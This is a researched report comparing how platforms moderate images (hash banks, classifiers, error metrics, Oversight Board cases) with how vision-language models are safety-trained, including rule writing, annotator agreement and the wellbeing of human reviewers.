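# Lessons from visual content moderation for the safety training of vision-language models

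## How platforms check images and how vision-language models are trained to be safe

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against the platform's rules and acting on whatever breaks them. Large platforms have moderated pictures and video for well over a decade, using software and human reviewers paid by the platform or one of its contractors. Vision-language models are newer. These AI models take images and text together and answer in text, and some also make or edit images. A user might photograph a rash, a contract or a broken boiler and ask a question about it. The developer wants the model to help with nearly all such requests, and uses safety training to teach it when to refuse and when to answer with care.

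Developers of vision-language models have run into three problems that platforms know well. People alter files so that detection software misses them. The meaning of a picture often depends on its caption or on what somebody wants to do with it. And people have to look at the worst material, which harms some of them. What developers can learn from platforms depends on how closely safety training resembles platform moderation. This section compares the two by following one photograph, of a wounded man lying in a street after an explosion, through both.

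### The photograph on a platform

A user posts the photograph with a line of text under it, and the platform receives it along with a huge number of other posts. TikTok users published more than 42.2 billion videos between April and June 2026, and the company removed about 188.3 million of them, or 0.4%, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Watching every video for ten seconds would have taken some 234,000 reviewers, each working 500 hours that quarter. TikTok therefore relies mostly on software, and automated systems accounted for 97.4% of the removals.

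The software typically begins with a hash bank, a stored list of fingerprints of images that the platform has already judged. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a US advocacy group, described the process in a comment on a case at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Someone identifies an image that the platform wants to catch, and a program turns it into a fingerprint, then fingerprints each new upload and looks for a match. This finds only images already in the bank, so it misses new photographs. The match also doesn't depend on why somebody posted the picture. That hardly matters for sexual abuse images of children, because sharing them for any reason is illegal almost everywhere. But the reason is very important for the picture of the wounded man, because a group boasting of the attack and a reporter documenting it could both post the same image.

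Hash matching is spreading nonetheless. The *Statement* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, recommends that certain services use it to find intimate images shared without consent. The share of matches that a person should check is a matter of judgement. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) suggests a larger share where a service has set its matching to catch as much as possible or relies on unverified hashes, and a smaller share where the service has good grounds to trust the matches and a delay would leave the victim exposed.

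If nothing in the bank matches, a model called a classifier scores how likely the photograph is to belong to a category such as nudity or graphic violence. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, violent and graphic, and a separate system that determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a reviewer. The system acts when the score is above a threshold, and a platform can have several thresholds. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) described software that may remove a post when it is near-certain of a violation and otherwise puts the post in a queue for reviewers, where likely violations, severe harms and fast-spreading posts get priority.

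Reviewers work through a queue of such posts. They can judge some at a glance, but others require knowledge of a language or of how a group uses a slur about itself. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) describes sending those to reviewers with the right expertise, who can pass them up to policy specialists. Classifiers learn from thousands of past human judgements, so a reviewer's misreading of a rule can affect how the software handles later posts.

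A platform may remove our photograph, leave it up as it is, or put it behind a warning screen that viewers have to click through. Meta's *Providing context on sensitive or misleading content* (2025) lists violent imagery and some forms of nudity among the material that gets a screen on Facebook. Facebook can also hide the post from under-18s or stop recommending it. Users can appeal a removal.

A real case went through nearly all of these stages. In November 2023 an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. The caption condemned the attack. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2024) recounts that Meta had lowered the threshold of its violence classifier after 7 October, when graphic posts surged, and had accepted that this would remove more harmless posts. Its software removed the video, then rejected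 the user's appeal because the classifier's score was high. Such an appeal seems unlikely to correct mistakes, since the same kind of model makes the same judgment again. The user then went to the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds and whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. After the Board picked the case, Meta conceded that it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which its rule banned, and that a post raising awareness should have stayed up behind a warning screen either way. It restored the video with a warning screen and an age limit, and put a copy in a bank, this time so that identical uploads would stay up with the same restrictions.

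Human reviewers make the same mistake. The Oversight Board's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* (2026) deals in part with a video, posted by an Indian news organisation, in which a woman films and confronts a man groping her on a bus. Reviewers judged the video a violation, policy specialists agreed, and another human review upheld the removal on appeal. Meta's rules had an exception for posts that raise awareness, but an internal reviewer with regional expertise had concluded that it did not apply. Meta reversed the decision only after the Board took the case.

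Moderation work is now shifting further from people to software. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a phased move to more advanced AI systems. Each system must outperform the existing process in tests before Meta deploys it. People will still write policy and make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those on final appeals over disabled accounts.

### How a perceptual hash works

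The fingerprint in a hash bank is a perceptual hash, a short string of bits that stays nearly the same when somebody slightly changes the image. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if even one pixel changes, so it can confirm that two files are identical but can't find a copy that somebody has saved in another format.

Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) works through a toy version:

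1. Turn the picture grey and shrink it.
2. Cut it into a grid of five squares by five.
3. Average the brightness within each square.
4. Write 1 for a square brighter than the average of all 25, and 0 for a darker one.
5. Read the digits off row by row.

The first fingerprint below comes from Ofcom's sample picture. Suppose somebody reposts the picture with a small dark logo in the bottom right corner. The last square drops below the average, so its 1 becomes a 0. The logo also lowers the average slightly, so another square that was just below the average is now just above it, and its 0 becomes a 1.

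| Picture | Fingerprint, row by row |
|---|---|
| Original | 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011 |
| Copy with a logo | 01000 01010 01011 01111 11010 |

The strings differ in 2 places out of 25. The comparison uses only this count, known as the Hamming distance. The platform picks a cut-off and treats any pair at or below it as a match. Two unrelated pictures would differ by chance in about half their bits, which is 12 or 13.

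Working systems use longer strings. PDQ, which Facebook released publicly in 2019, produces 256 bits. Cole (2026) explains in *Similarity at scale* that the program makes a grey, blurred version of the image, shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels, and re-expresses it as a mixture of broad and fine light-and-dark waves (a discrete cosine transform). Each bit then records whether one of those waves contributes more or less than the median. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) report in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* that PDQ's developers treat a distance of 30 or less as a confident match, while two images picked at random should differ in 128 bits on average. In Cole's example, compressing the file changed 2 bits, and a picture with a quite different structure differed in 120. Heavier edits can push a copy's distance above 30.

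The string records the layout of light and dark in a picture, not what the picture shows. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. Similarly, if a second photographer had taken a picture of the wounded man from across the street, it would not match the one in the bank.

### Counting the errors

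Platforms and model developers describe mistakes with the same few quantities. In an invented example, users upload 100,000 pictures, 200 of which break the rule on graphic violence, and the platform tries one classifier at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Rule-breaking, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Rule-breaking, missed | Harmless, left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 30 | 80 | 99,770 |
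| 0.6 | 180 | 420 | 20 | 99,380 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that break the rules, here 200 in 100,000, or 0.2%. Changing the threshold does not affect it. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules. At a threshold of 0.9, precision is 120 out of 150, or 80%; at 0.6, it is 180 out of 600, or 30%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the classifier flags. At 0.9, recall is 120 out of 200, or 60%; at 0.6, it is 180 out of 200, or 90%. Lowering the threshold therefore raised recall but reduced precision, and Meta made the same trade-off in October 2023.

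F1 combines precision and recall in a single score from 0 to 1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 0.69 at the higher threshold and 0.45 at the lower. Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, it stays close to the smaller of the two, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. But F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, and a platform may have good reason to value one more than the other.

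Precision at the 0.6 threshold is poor more because rule-breaking pictures are rare than because the classifier is bad. It wrongly flags only 420 of the 99,800 harmless pictures, about 0.4%, but harmless pictures outnumber rule-breaking ones by 499 to 1. The same classifier would have a precision above 99% on a test set in which half the pictures break the rule, so a precision figure means little without the prevalence.

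Meta publishes some of these numbers. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, for all kinds of content, not only pictures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) had similarly reported that about one removal in ten was a mistake, and that mistaken removals made up less than one in a thousand of all pieces of content produced. Even that small share could be a large number of mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a total of hundreds of billions of pieces a quarter, and one in a thousand of just one hundred billion is a hundred million.

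Prevalence is harder to measure because someone has to review content that nobody flagged. Meta estimates it by labelling samples, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a rise in measured graphic violence on Facebook to better training of the labelling, so measured prevalence can change even when the amount of violating content has not. Meta also counts views, whereas the definition above counts items, so a picture seen a million times carries far more weight than one seen twice. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) explained one apparent rise in nudity on Instagram by noting that views of the violating content had not increased. On Meta's measure, graphic violence stood at 0.20 to 0.21% on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. Nudity and sexual activity stood at 0.07 to 0.08%, down from 0.10 to 0.11% two quarters earlier. Meta credits this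 fall to moderating with large language models, which are closely related to the vision-language models discussed in this report.

Recall is the hardest to measure. According to allAfrica, TikTok removed 99.5% of its deleted videos before any user reported them. That is a share of the videos TikTok removed, so it can't be read as recall, which would also have to count the videos that everyone missed. TikTok reinstated 6.3 million videos after appeals, about 3% of the number removed. This figure likewise only partly indicates precision, because it excludes wrongly removed videos whose users didn't appeal.

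### The photograph in a vision-language model

Another user gives the same photograph to a vision-language model and asks, "How do I stop the bleeding?" In a common design, the request passes through three parts.

The image encoder cuts the picture into small squares and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. A 336 × 336 pixel picture cut into 14 × 14 pixel squares yields 576 vectors (24 × 24). Each layer of the encoder adjusts every vector using the others, so that the vector for a dark red square comes to reflect that the square is part of a sleeve and not a wall. Developers often train the encoder beforehand on very large collections of captioned pictures.

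The connector, often a small neural network, converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own vector. The photograph therefore reaches the model as a few hundred extra vectors alongside the user's question.

The language model processes the picture and question together and calculates the probability of each possible next token. The system selects one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This process does not check the photograph against a list or give it a separate score for graphic violence. The same calculation produces both the first-aid advice and any caution the model shows about blood and injury. A developer who has used text to train the language model to refuse a dangerous request therefore cannot assume it will still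 refuse when part of the request is a picture.

Developers can add safety at several points, starting with the training data. The platforms' tools can be used there almost unchanged. A hash bank can screen out known abuse images, and classifiers can remove some of the other unwanted material. But filtering too much makes the model less useful. In our example, a model that had never seen a wound would be of little help to someone kneeling beside an injured person.

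The developer next trains the model's behaviour by showing it pictures with questions and good answers, some of which are refusals and some of which help with part of the request. In a further round, people or other models compare alternative answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers can also give a finished model a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions included in every conversation. This costs much less than training but seems to do less. Yang and Crosier Samuel, in their notes on a Harvard course in AI safety, report an experiment by Hugh Van Deventer that compared a small open model with a safety-trained version of it. The experiment tested for over-refusal, which means declining a request that the model should have answered. Each model ran with no instructions, a one-line instruction, eight principles, thirty rules, and combinations of these.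 The choice of model made far more difference than the choice of instructions, and this was also true for other safety-trained models. It was a classroom experiment on text alone, so it is only weak evidence about pictures.

Finally, a developer can add guard models, which are separate models that check what goes into the main model or what comes out of it. One guard can examine the photograph and the question before the vision-language model answers, and another can examine the draft answer. Guard models work like the platforms' classifiers, with scores, thresholds, precision and recall. Yang and Crosier Samuel, drawing on a guest lecture by Ziad Reslan of OpenAI's product policy team, describe a typical arrangement in which a safety classifier checks outputs before users see them and flags high-risk cases, such as somebody planning an imminent attack, for a person to review. Only a tiny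 fraction of conversations are flagged this way.

### Where the two systems differ

When the platform judges the photograph, the post already exists, and most of the available measures control who sees it. Warning screens and age limits, for example, change the audience but leave the post intact. A model's developer has no audience to manage. Yang and Crosier Samuel place chatbots between Facebook, where people expect a good deal of moderation, and Google Docs, where nobody expects private drafts to be moderated. Users also regard their conversations with a chatbot as private, but the chatbot helps produce the output, and users may then share it or act on it in ways the developer cannot foresee.

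Privacy also removes much of the evidence about purpose. A post comes with a caption, an account with a history, and viewers who can report it. In the two bus harassment cases, the Oversight Board found clear signals in the captions that the posts were meant to raise awareness, and users' reports brought both videos to reviewers. The reviewers still got it wrong, which suggests how much harder the job is with less evidence. A model has only the picture, the question and whatever the user said earlier. Nobody else sees the conversation, and a user who wanted a harmful answer and got one will not report it.

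If a user sends a model a photograph of an injured man and asks "How do I stop the bleeding?", there is little doubt about what the user wants. "What did this to him?" is more ambiguous, because a medic, a war crimes investigator, or someone who wants to injure another person the same way could send the same photograph with the same words. A hash bank offers little help here, even if it already holds the picture. Hash banks work well on platforms because people repost the same file many times, but a model can receive an old photograph with a new question.

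Platforms and model developers also correct mistakes differently. Meta could change a threshold within weeks of an event and, in principle, change it back. A developer can do the same with a guard model, but changing what the main model has learned takes further training, which may also change its answers to unrelated questions.

A model also has a wider range of possible responses than a platform, which chooses from a few actions. If a user asks what injured the man, the model can say that the wounds look like blast injuries, explain in general terms how investigators tell a blast from gunfire, turn to first aid, ask why the user wants to know, decline to discuss how to build such a device while answering everything else, or refuse outright. Precision and recall apply when each item is either flagged or not and someone can say which was right. They work well enough for a guard model, but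 to evaluate the answer itself, a developer needs graders who can judge how much it helped, whom it might have helped to do what, and whether a better answer was available. Two careful graders may well disagree on these judgments.

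## Writing the rules for images and labelling by them

People who grade a model's answers or label its training data need rules before they start. A rule usually begins as an aim, such as "no sexual content". Most people would accept that aim but apply it differently. One reviewer might remove a photograph of a woman breastfeeding, a Renaissance nude and a diagram from a biology textbook, while another would leave all three up. A model trained on both reviewers' labels would learn from contradictory examples.

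### From an aim to a rule

A rule needs a definition of what it covers, a reason, detailed tests and exceptions if two people are to apply it the same way. Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* has all of these. Meta gives two reasons for the rule: some viewers are sensitive to nudity because of their culture or age, and sexual images may show children or people who never agreed to share them. The rule covers photographs, videos and digital images, including AI-generated ones, whether or not they look real. It replaces "nudity" with a list of things a reviewer can look for, such as visible genitals or a close-up of bare buttocks. Some of the tests are very detailed. For example, squeezing a breast counts as sexual activity only if the fingers are curved and the grip shows both marks and a clear change of shape. Two reviewers in different countries could apply this oddly worded test and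 agree, but they might disagree about whether an image is "sexually suggestive".

The exceptions mostly change what Meta does with an image, so the rule has several outcomes.

| What Meta does | Examples |
|---|---|
| Removes the image for everyone | Photographs of visible genitals or explicit sex, unless an exception applies |
| Shows it to adults only, with a label | Nudity in the context of famine, genocide or war crimes; gender confirmation surgery |
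| Shows it to adults only | Erotic dancing; sexual activity visible only as body outlines |
| Shows it with a label | Childbirth; self-examination for cancer |
| Allows it, sometimes with a label or age limit | Breastfeeding; protest; mastectomy scars |

Even this text leaves room for dispute. Under one line, Meta removes pictures of genitals even when a digital overlay obscures them, but under another it restricts nudity "covered only by digital overlay" to adult viewers. A reviewer who sees a sticker over somebody's genitals could cite either line. Internal guidance may well settle the point, but reviewers then have to know it. According to an article summarised by Yang and Crosier Samuel, Facebook's contracted reviewers worked from the community guidelines, a 15,000-word document of known questions, and internal updates that sometimes arrived late.

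A more systematic way to write tests is to split the aim into separate features of the picture. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this in *ICM-Assistant* to keep "sexy" images away from children under 13. They combined three features (how much of the body is bare, what the person is doing and where the camera focuses) into 35 short descriptions. A strict rule limited clothing styles and exposed skin, while a looser one banned only sexual poses. To change rules, the team only had to relabel the combinations.

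They then trained separate models for the two rules. Before training, a small open model called LLaVA-1.5 matched the strict rule's labels on 79% of validation images and the looser rule's on 68%. After training, the figures were 99% and 97%. These scores show that a model can learn a clearly divided rule, but they are weaker evidence of how it would label unfamiliar pictures, because the validation images came from the same collection as the training images.

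### The napalm photograph

Reviewers can apply a detailed rule consistently and still get the wrong answer every time. The 1972 photograph *The Terror of War* shows nine-year-old Kim Phuc running naked down a road in Vietnam after napalm burned her. *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform’s Biggest Content Controversies* (Toh, 2016) cites two former employees who said that Facebook's trainers had used this photograph as an example of what to remove. The trainers acknowledged its historical importance, but it showed a naked child in distress, photographed without her consent.

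In 2016 a Facebook reviewer removed the picture from a Norwegian user's account. The newspaper *Aftenposten* printed it on the front page and posted it on Facebook, which removed it again. Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, then posted it, and Facebook removed that copy too. Fortune (2016) reported that the company also suspended some of the accounts involved. Facebook at first defended the removals, arguing that it would be difficult to allow one photograph of a naked child and forbid others. A day later it restored the picture.

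The reviewers applied the rule as they had been trained to, and any two of them would probably have agreed. The rule itself was at fault because it had no exception for historic images. But Facebook's worry was reasonable. Justin Osofsky, who ran the company's community operations, wrote that there is often no clear line between a nude or violent image of historic significance and one without it. An exception therefore needs its own tests, or reviewers will have to guess which images qualify.

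Facebook's remedy was to escalate hard cases. Fortune's *Facebook Will Remove Fewer Pictures in Wake of Vietnam Photo Flap* (2016) quotes Patrick Walker, a Facebook director, on a faster escalation process and a plan to allow more newsworthy posts that break the rules. Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* dates the resulting "newsworthiness allowance" to October 2016. Staff weigh the public interest in a post against the risk of harm, considering, for example, whether the country is at war or holding an election. They rarely grant the allowance. Meta recorded 44 in the year to June 2025, up from 32 the year before, and 20 of the 44 were for politicians.

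This works badly for an unknown person's video, though it may work for a famous picture that a prime minister is willing to post. The Oversight Board's *Sudan graphic video* shows the problem. After the military coup in October 2021, a user posted footage of a person with a severe head wound lying beside a car, with a caption telling people not to trust the military. Meta said its violence rule was meant partly to let people raise awareness of human rights abuses. But the rule banned videos showing dismemberment outside medical settings, and neither the rule nor the internal instructions to reviewers made an exception for raising awareness. A reviewer removed the video. Specialists granted an allowance three days after the post, but a miscommunication kept the video offline for nearly five weeks.

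Meta had granted 17 such allowances under its violence rule in a year, and had removed 90.7 million pieces of content under the same rule in the first three quarters of 2021. The Board thought it unlikely that only 17 deserved to stay up, and recommended writing the exception into the rule.

Writing exceptions into the rule matters even more for a vision-language model, because the model answers within seconds and no executive sees the request. If the rule lacks an exception for history, the labels will probably lack it too, and the model will learn to refuse a history teacher along with everyone else. Meta has only partly fixed this in its own rules. Its nudity rule now has an exception for war crimes, but that rule concerns adults, and Meta says it allows the napalm photograph, which shows a child, under its newsworthiness allowance.

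### Do detailed rules help a model?

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested how much of a platform's policy a vision-language model needs. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. It has four sets of 1,000:

- **Random posts**, drawn evenly from each month between March and December 2025.
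- **Moderated posts**, which Bluesky had given one of nine labels, such as porn, graphic media or threat.
- **Near-moderated posts**, which closely resemble the moderated ones but carry no label.
- **Safe posts**, from verified news organisations, universities, governments and similar bodies.

Two of the researchers labelled 100 posts as a pilot, discussed every disagreement and wrote down how to decide difficult cases. They then labelled all 4,000 posts independently, and a third researcher settled the remaining disputes. They judged 2.7% of the random posts harmful, 83.7% of the moderated posts, 34.6% of the near-moderated posts and none of the safe ones. They therefore rejected about one in six of Bluesky's labels and found many harmful posts that Bluesky had missed.

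The team gave the models versions of the policy that differed in detail. The shortest defined each label in one sentence (242 words). Other versions added the reasons behind the policy, taken from Bluesky's community guidelines (1,574 words), detailed rules on what each label covers and excludes (1,198 words), or both. Because Bluesky does not publish its reviewers' rules, the team had an AI model draft the detailed rules for most labels from the documentation of Hive, a commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses.

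Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Reasons also helped some models, but by less. Adding reasons to the detailed rules slightly increased flagging again. The exceptions in the detailed rules probably explain much of the gain. The labels alone only ban "crude language", whereas the detailed rules permit swearing at a situation or an object. The human annotators had likewise treated untargeted strong language as safe.

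The extra text changed few individual decisions. On the random posts, two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, gave the same verdict on 95 to 96% of posts regardless of how much of the policy they were given. But when only about 25 posts in 1,000 are harmful, no longer flagging 10 or 20 harmless ones improves precision a good deal. The results with the full policy were as follows.

| System | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, near-moderated posts |
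|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0 |

Bluesky's zero in the last column means little because the researchers built that set from posts Bluesky had not labelled. Every model in the table scored 0.92 on the moderated posts. Scores fell to 0.60 or less on random posts, largely because of the difference in prevalence.

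The random-post scores also rest on very few harmful posts, probably 24. A rate of 2.7% would mean 27, but an appendix to the paper gives 2.4%, and the recall figures fit 24. Gemini's recall of 0.67 then means it caught 16 of the 24, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.82. (Using 18 out of 27 gives 0.48 to 0.81.) So the best model might miss anywhere from just under a fifth to about half of the harmful posts on Bluesky. Estimating its recall to within five percentage points would take about 340 harmful posts, and finding that many would mean labelling about 14,000 random posts.

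Gemini's advantage over Bluesky's system holds despite this uncertainty. Bluesky's system caught 3 of the 24 harmful posts, and the interval for its recall, about 0.04 to 0.31, does not overlap with Gemini's. The ranking of the models is much less certain, because Gemini and Gemma both caught 16 harmful posts and Gemini's higher F1 comes from about nine fewer false alarms.

The comparison is also a little unfair to Bluesky, whose software acts only on high scores. For instance, it applies the self-harm label when Hive's score reaches 0.96. Human moderators apply the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats, and they can't look at every post. Bluesky's system flagged no harmless posts in the random set, whereas nearly half of Gemini's flags were wrong. Flagging harmless posts at Gemini's rate would have produced about 15 million false alarms among the 1.14 billion Bluesky posts the researchers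 collected from ten months of 2025.

### Rules or worked examples

A developer could also show the model past decisions and let it infer the rule. Majumdar and colleagues gave the models the labels plus ten moderated posts for each label and ten safe posts. The most typical posts for each label worked best as examples. With these, Gemini scored 0.59 on random posts, almost the same as with written rules. Gemma's score fell from 0.52 to 0.47. Although it caught 22 of the 24 harmful posts instead of 16, it raised many more false alarms.

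Including examples in the prompt made labelling slower and more expensive, because the model also has to process their pictures. Gemma ran more than six times slower. The cost of labelling the whole benchmark rose from $41 to about $113 with Gemini, and from $63 to about $2,000 with GPT-5.6 Terra. With examples in the prompt, Google's interface also blocked 11.4% of the moderated posts, which is a practical problem for anyone who wants to label harmful images with another company's model.

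The precedents most similar to the post being judged made the worst examples. Across ten models, the share of harmless random posts wrongly flagged was 13.6% with typical examples, 17.2% with randomly chosen ones and 28.7% with the most similar ones. This is probably because a harmless post with some swearing was shown with similar posts that Bluesky had labelled rude, and few that it had passed. Developers who teach by precedent should include near misses, which are posts that look like violations but are not.

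The experiment does not rule out examples in general. The team did not test examples together with the detailed rules, because the prompts had no space for both. The examples were also Bluesky's own decisions, which the annotators often thought were wrong. Written rules have another advantage over examples, since a developer can change a sentence without finding and relabelling dozens of old cases.

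### Labelling the image, the text and the pair

The ModerationBench annotators reviewed each post's text and images together. Under their guidelines, a post was unsafe if either its text or an image broke a rule by itself. This standard could miss a post that is unsafe only when its text and images are combined. The joint meaning of an image and a text may be worse or more innocent than either part alone, as these invented examples show.

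| Image | Text | Image alone | Text alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wounded man | "How do I stop the bleeding?" | Graphic | Harmless | Harmless; the model should answer |
| An open grave | "Your room is ready, Anna" | Harmless | Harmless | A threat |
| A wartime propaganda poster | "What techniques does this use? It's for my history class" | Hateful | Harmless | Harmless; the model should answer |

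Annotators should therefore give three labels: one for the image, one for the text and one for the pair. Ideally, different people label the parts, because someone who has read "Your room is ready, Anna" will see the grave differently. Separate labels also help developers find the cause of a model's mistakes, while a single label for the pair would show only that the response was wrong. For example, if the model refuses the question about the poster, the developer can see that it reacted to the image and ignored the request.

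A safe-or-unsafe label may also be too coarse for borderline content. VLSU, another benchmark of image and text pairs, uses a three-level severity scale.

### Measuring agreement

If two annotators apply a rule alike, they should give the same labels more often than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa measures this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The ModerationBench annotators disagreed on 314 of the 4,000 posts and agreed on 3,686, so their observed agreement was 0.9215. About 30% of the posts ended up with a harmful label. Two people who each flagged 30% of posts at random would both flag the same post 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both pass it 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and

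kappa = (0.9215 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.813

This matches the figure in the paper, and researchers usually regard such a value as good. But kappa depends heavily on the mix of posts. In the random set, the annotators disagreed on only 31 of 1,000 posts (96.9% agreement). If each of them flagged about 2.7% of posts, chance alone would produce 94.7% agreement, and kappa would be only about 0.41. Gwet's AC1, which the same researchers used to compare models, estimates chance agreement differently and gives about 0.97 for the same counts.

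Since the same data gave such different answers, it helps to look at the number of posts behind them. In the random set, one annotator flagged 31 posts that the other passed. Both flagged at most about 27, since the final number of harmful posts was no higher. So they probably agreed on fewer than half of the posts that either of them flagged. This disagreement also makes the models' scores on random posts less reliable, because a "missed" post may be one that the annotators disputed. Anyone reporting kappa for a rare harm should also give the raw counts.

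### What disagreement can mean

Some disagreements show that a rule is unclear. The two annotators discussed their 31 disputes, improving the guidelines as they went, and settled 21. The other 10 went to the third researcher. If people agree after a short conversation, one of them probably missed something or the rule left something out. The developer can rewrite the rule and test it by checking whether two new annotators, who did not hear the conversation, agree more often.

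The remaining disputes may reflect different values. Most of the disagreements in ModerationBench were about rudeness, intolerance and threats. The models had similar trouble with a post that recommended punching Nazis as an American tradition. Gemma called it a threat and quoted the policy's ban on promoting violence, while Qwen allowed it and quoted the policy's line permitting provocative political opinions. Annotators might agree if Bluesky specified which rule takes priority, but somebody would first have to decide how much violent political talk the platform should tolerate.

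People found such cases hard to judge too. Two of the researchers reviewed the disputes between Gemma and Qwen and chose the better decision in each, but their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.27. Where Gemma had called a post rude and Qwen had called it safe, the two researchers agreed just 40% of the time.

The students in Yang and Crosier Samuel's class had a similar argument about a Facebook post that paired a picture of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, with a quotation. Some wanted it removed because it looked like an inspirational poster, and a viewer who didn't know its origin might take it as praise. Others pointed out that Meta banned content that "praises" or "substantially supports" such people, and doubted that the post did either. The class narrowly voted to leave it up, which was also the Oversight Board's decision. The students were answering two questions,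 how viewers would read the post and what the policy covered. A developer should ask annotators these questions separately, because evidence about viewers might settle the first and clearer policy wording might settle the second.

To detect a cultural difference, a developer needs to know which annotators disagreed. If annotators in one country keep labelling swimwear as sexual and annotators in another do not, even when both groups understand the rule, adding detail to the rule will not make them agree. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *VMODA* that judgements about unsuitable images vary between regions, cultures and communities. When such groups disagree, a majority vote only reflects which group had more annotators. The developer could write separate rules, as Wu and colleagues did, or find a response that both groups accept, such as a warning. Either way, it should keep every annotator's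 original label, because the final label does not show that they disagreed.

Labelling mistakes that nobody catches can spread, because other researchers use public datasets to train and test their own models. Bao and colleagues found inconsistent or disputed labels in several public datasets of unsuitable images and sent corrections to the maintainers. Maintainers of two of the datasets confirmed the changes.

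### What AI developers publish about images

AI developers now publish rules as well. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It starts from broad aims such as helping users, preventing serious harm and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. OpenAI's rules outrank the instructions of a business that builds on the model, which outrank the user's. The same photograph and question could therefore get different answers in a medical app and a homework app, whereas a platform's rules apply to a post wherever it appears on the site.

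The developer's rules on images also depend on facts that an image may not show. Most of Meta's tests for nudity depend on what a reviewer can see. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, last updated in July 2025, forbids users to edit images of real people without their explicit consent, or to create images in order to impersonate, harass or intimidate. If a user uploads a photograph of a woman and asks the model to change her clothes, annotators can't tell from the photograph whether she agreed. OpenAI would need a further test, such as whether the user claims to be the woman, and users can lie. Some of Meta's rules raise the same difficulty. It bans videos that focus on somebody's body without that person's knowledge, and it needs extra context before it can allow satire.

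Models that make images raise a further problem, because the same picture can answer different requests. Ziad Reslan of OpenAI gave Yang and Crosier Samuel's class the example of Donald Trump in front of an American flag. The picture is unremarkable if the user asked for exactly that, but it is a political opinion if the user asked who the best US president was. Annotators therefore have to see the request as well as the image. The students also voted on which of several images a model should be allowed to make, including a Renaissance-style beheading and a plane hitting the Eiffel Tower. They then tried to write rules that fitted their votes, but all their rules had loopholes.

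The possible responses differ too. Besides acting on a post, Meta can restrict the account, and it stopped the user in the Sudan case from posting for 30 days. A model's developer has to decide what the answer should contain and, separately, whether to act against the user. OpenAI says a human reviewer can dismiss a flagged case. For a serious offence, the company can disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones. Users can appeal, and OpenAI refers some cases to the police. For sexual abuse material involving children, OpenAI bans the account immediately and reports the user to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such reports. It does this for requests as well as uploads, so it can report a user who never had an image.

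This wider range makes agreement harder to measure. Two annotators may both call a request unsafe, but one would have the model explain the subject in general terms and the other would ban the user. Kappa calculated on the labels "safe" and "unsafe" would count this as agreement, so developers need to ask annotators which response they would choose.

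## Protecting the people who look at harmful images

Somebody has to look at a harmful image to label it. Platform reviewers have done this work longest, so most of what researchers know about the harm and how to reduce it comes from them. There is fairly good evidence that many reviewers are distressed, but much weaker evidence that the usual protections work, including the blurring and greyscale tools that Facebook offers.

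### How common is the harm?

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed reviewers at an international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. Of the company's roughly 200 reviewers, 160 answered, which is a high rate for this kind of research. Their earlier work relied on an anonymous online survey, which people harmed by the job may have been more inclined to fill in.

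The reviewers answered ten questions about their past week, and their answers were scored for distress from 0 to 40. Moderate to severe distress affected 24.4% of them, and a third scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression. Their average score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a study of 535 adults in the general population. The share with moderate to severe distress was higher in the earlier online survey, at 34.6%. Self-selection may have inflated that figure somewhat, but it is hard to say by how much because the two groups also differed in age, sex and region.

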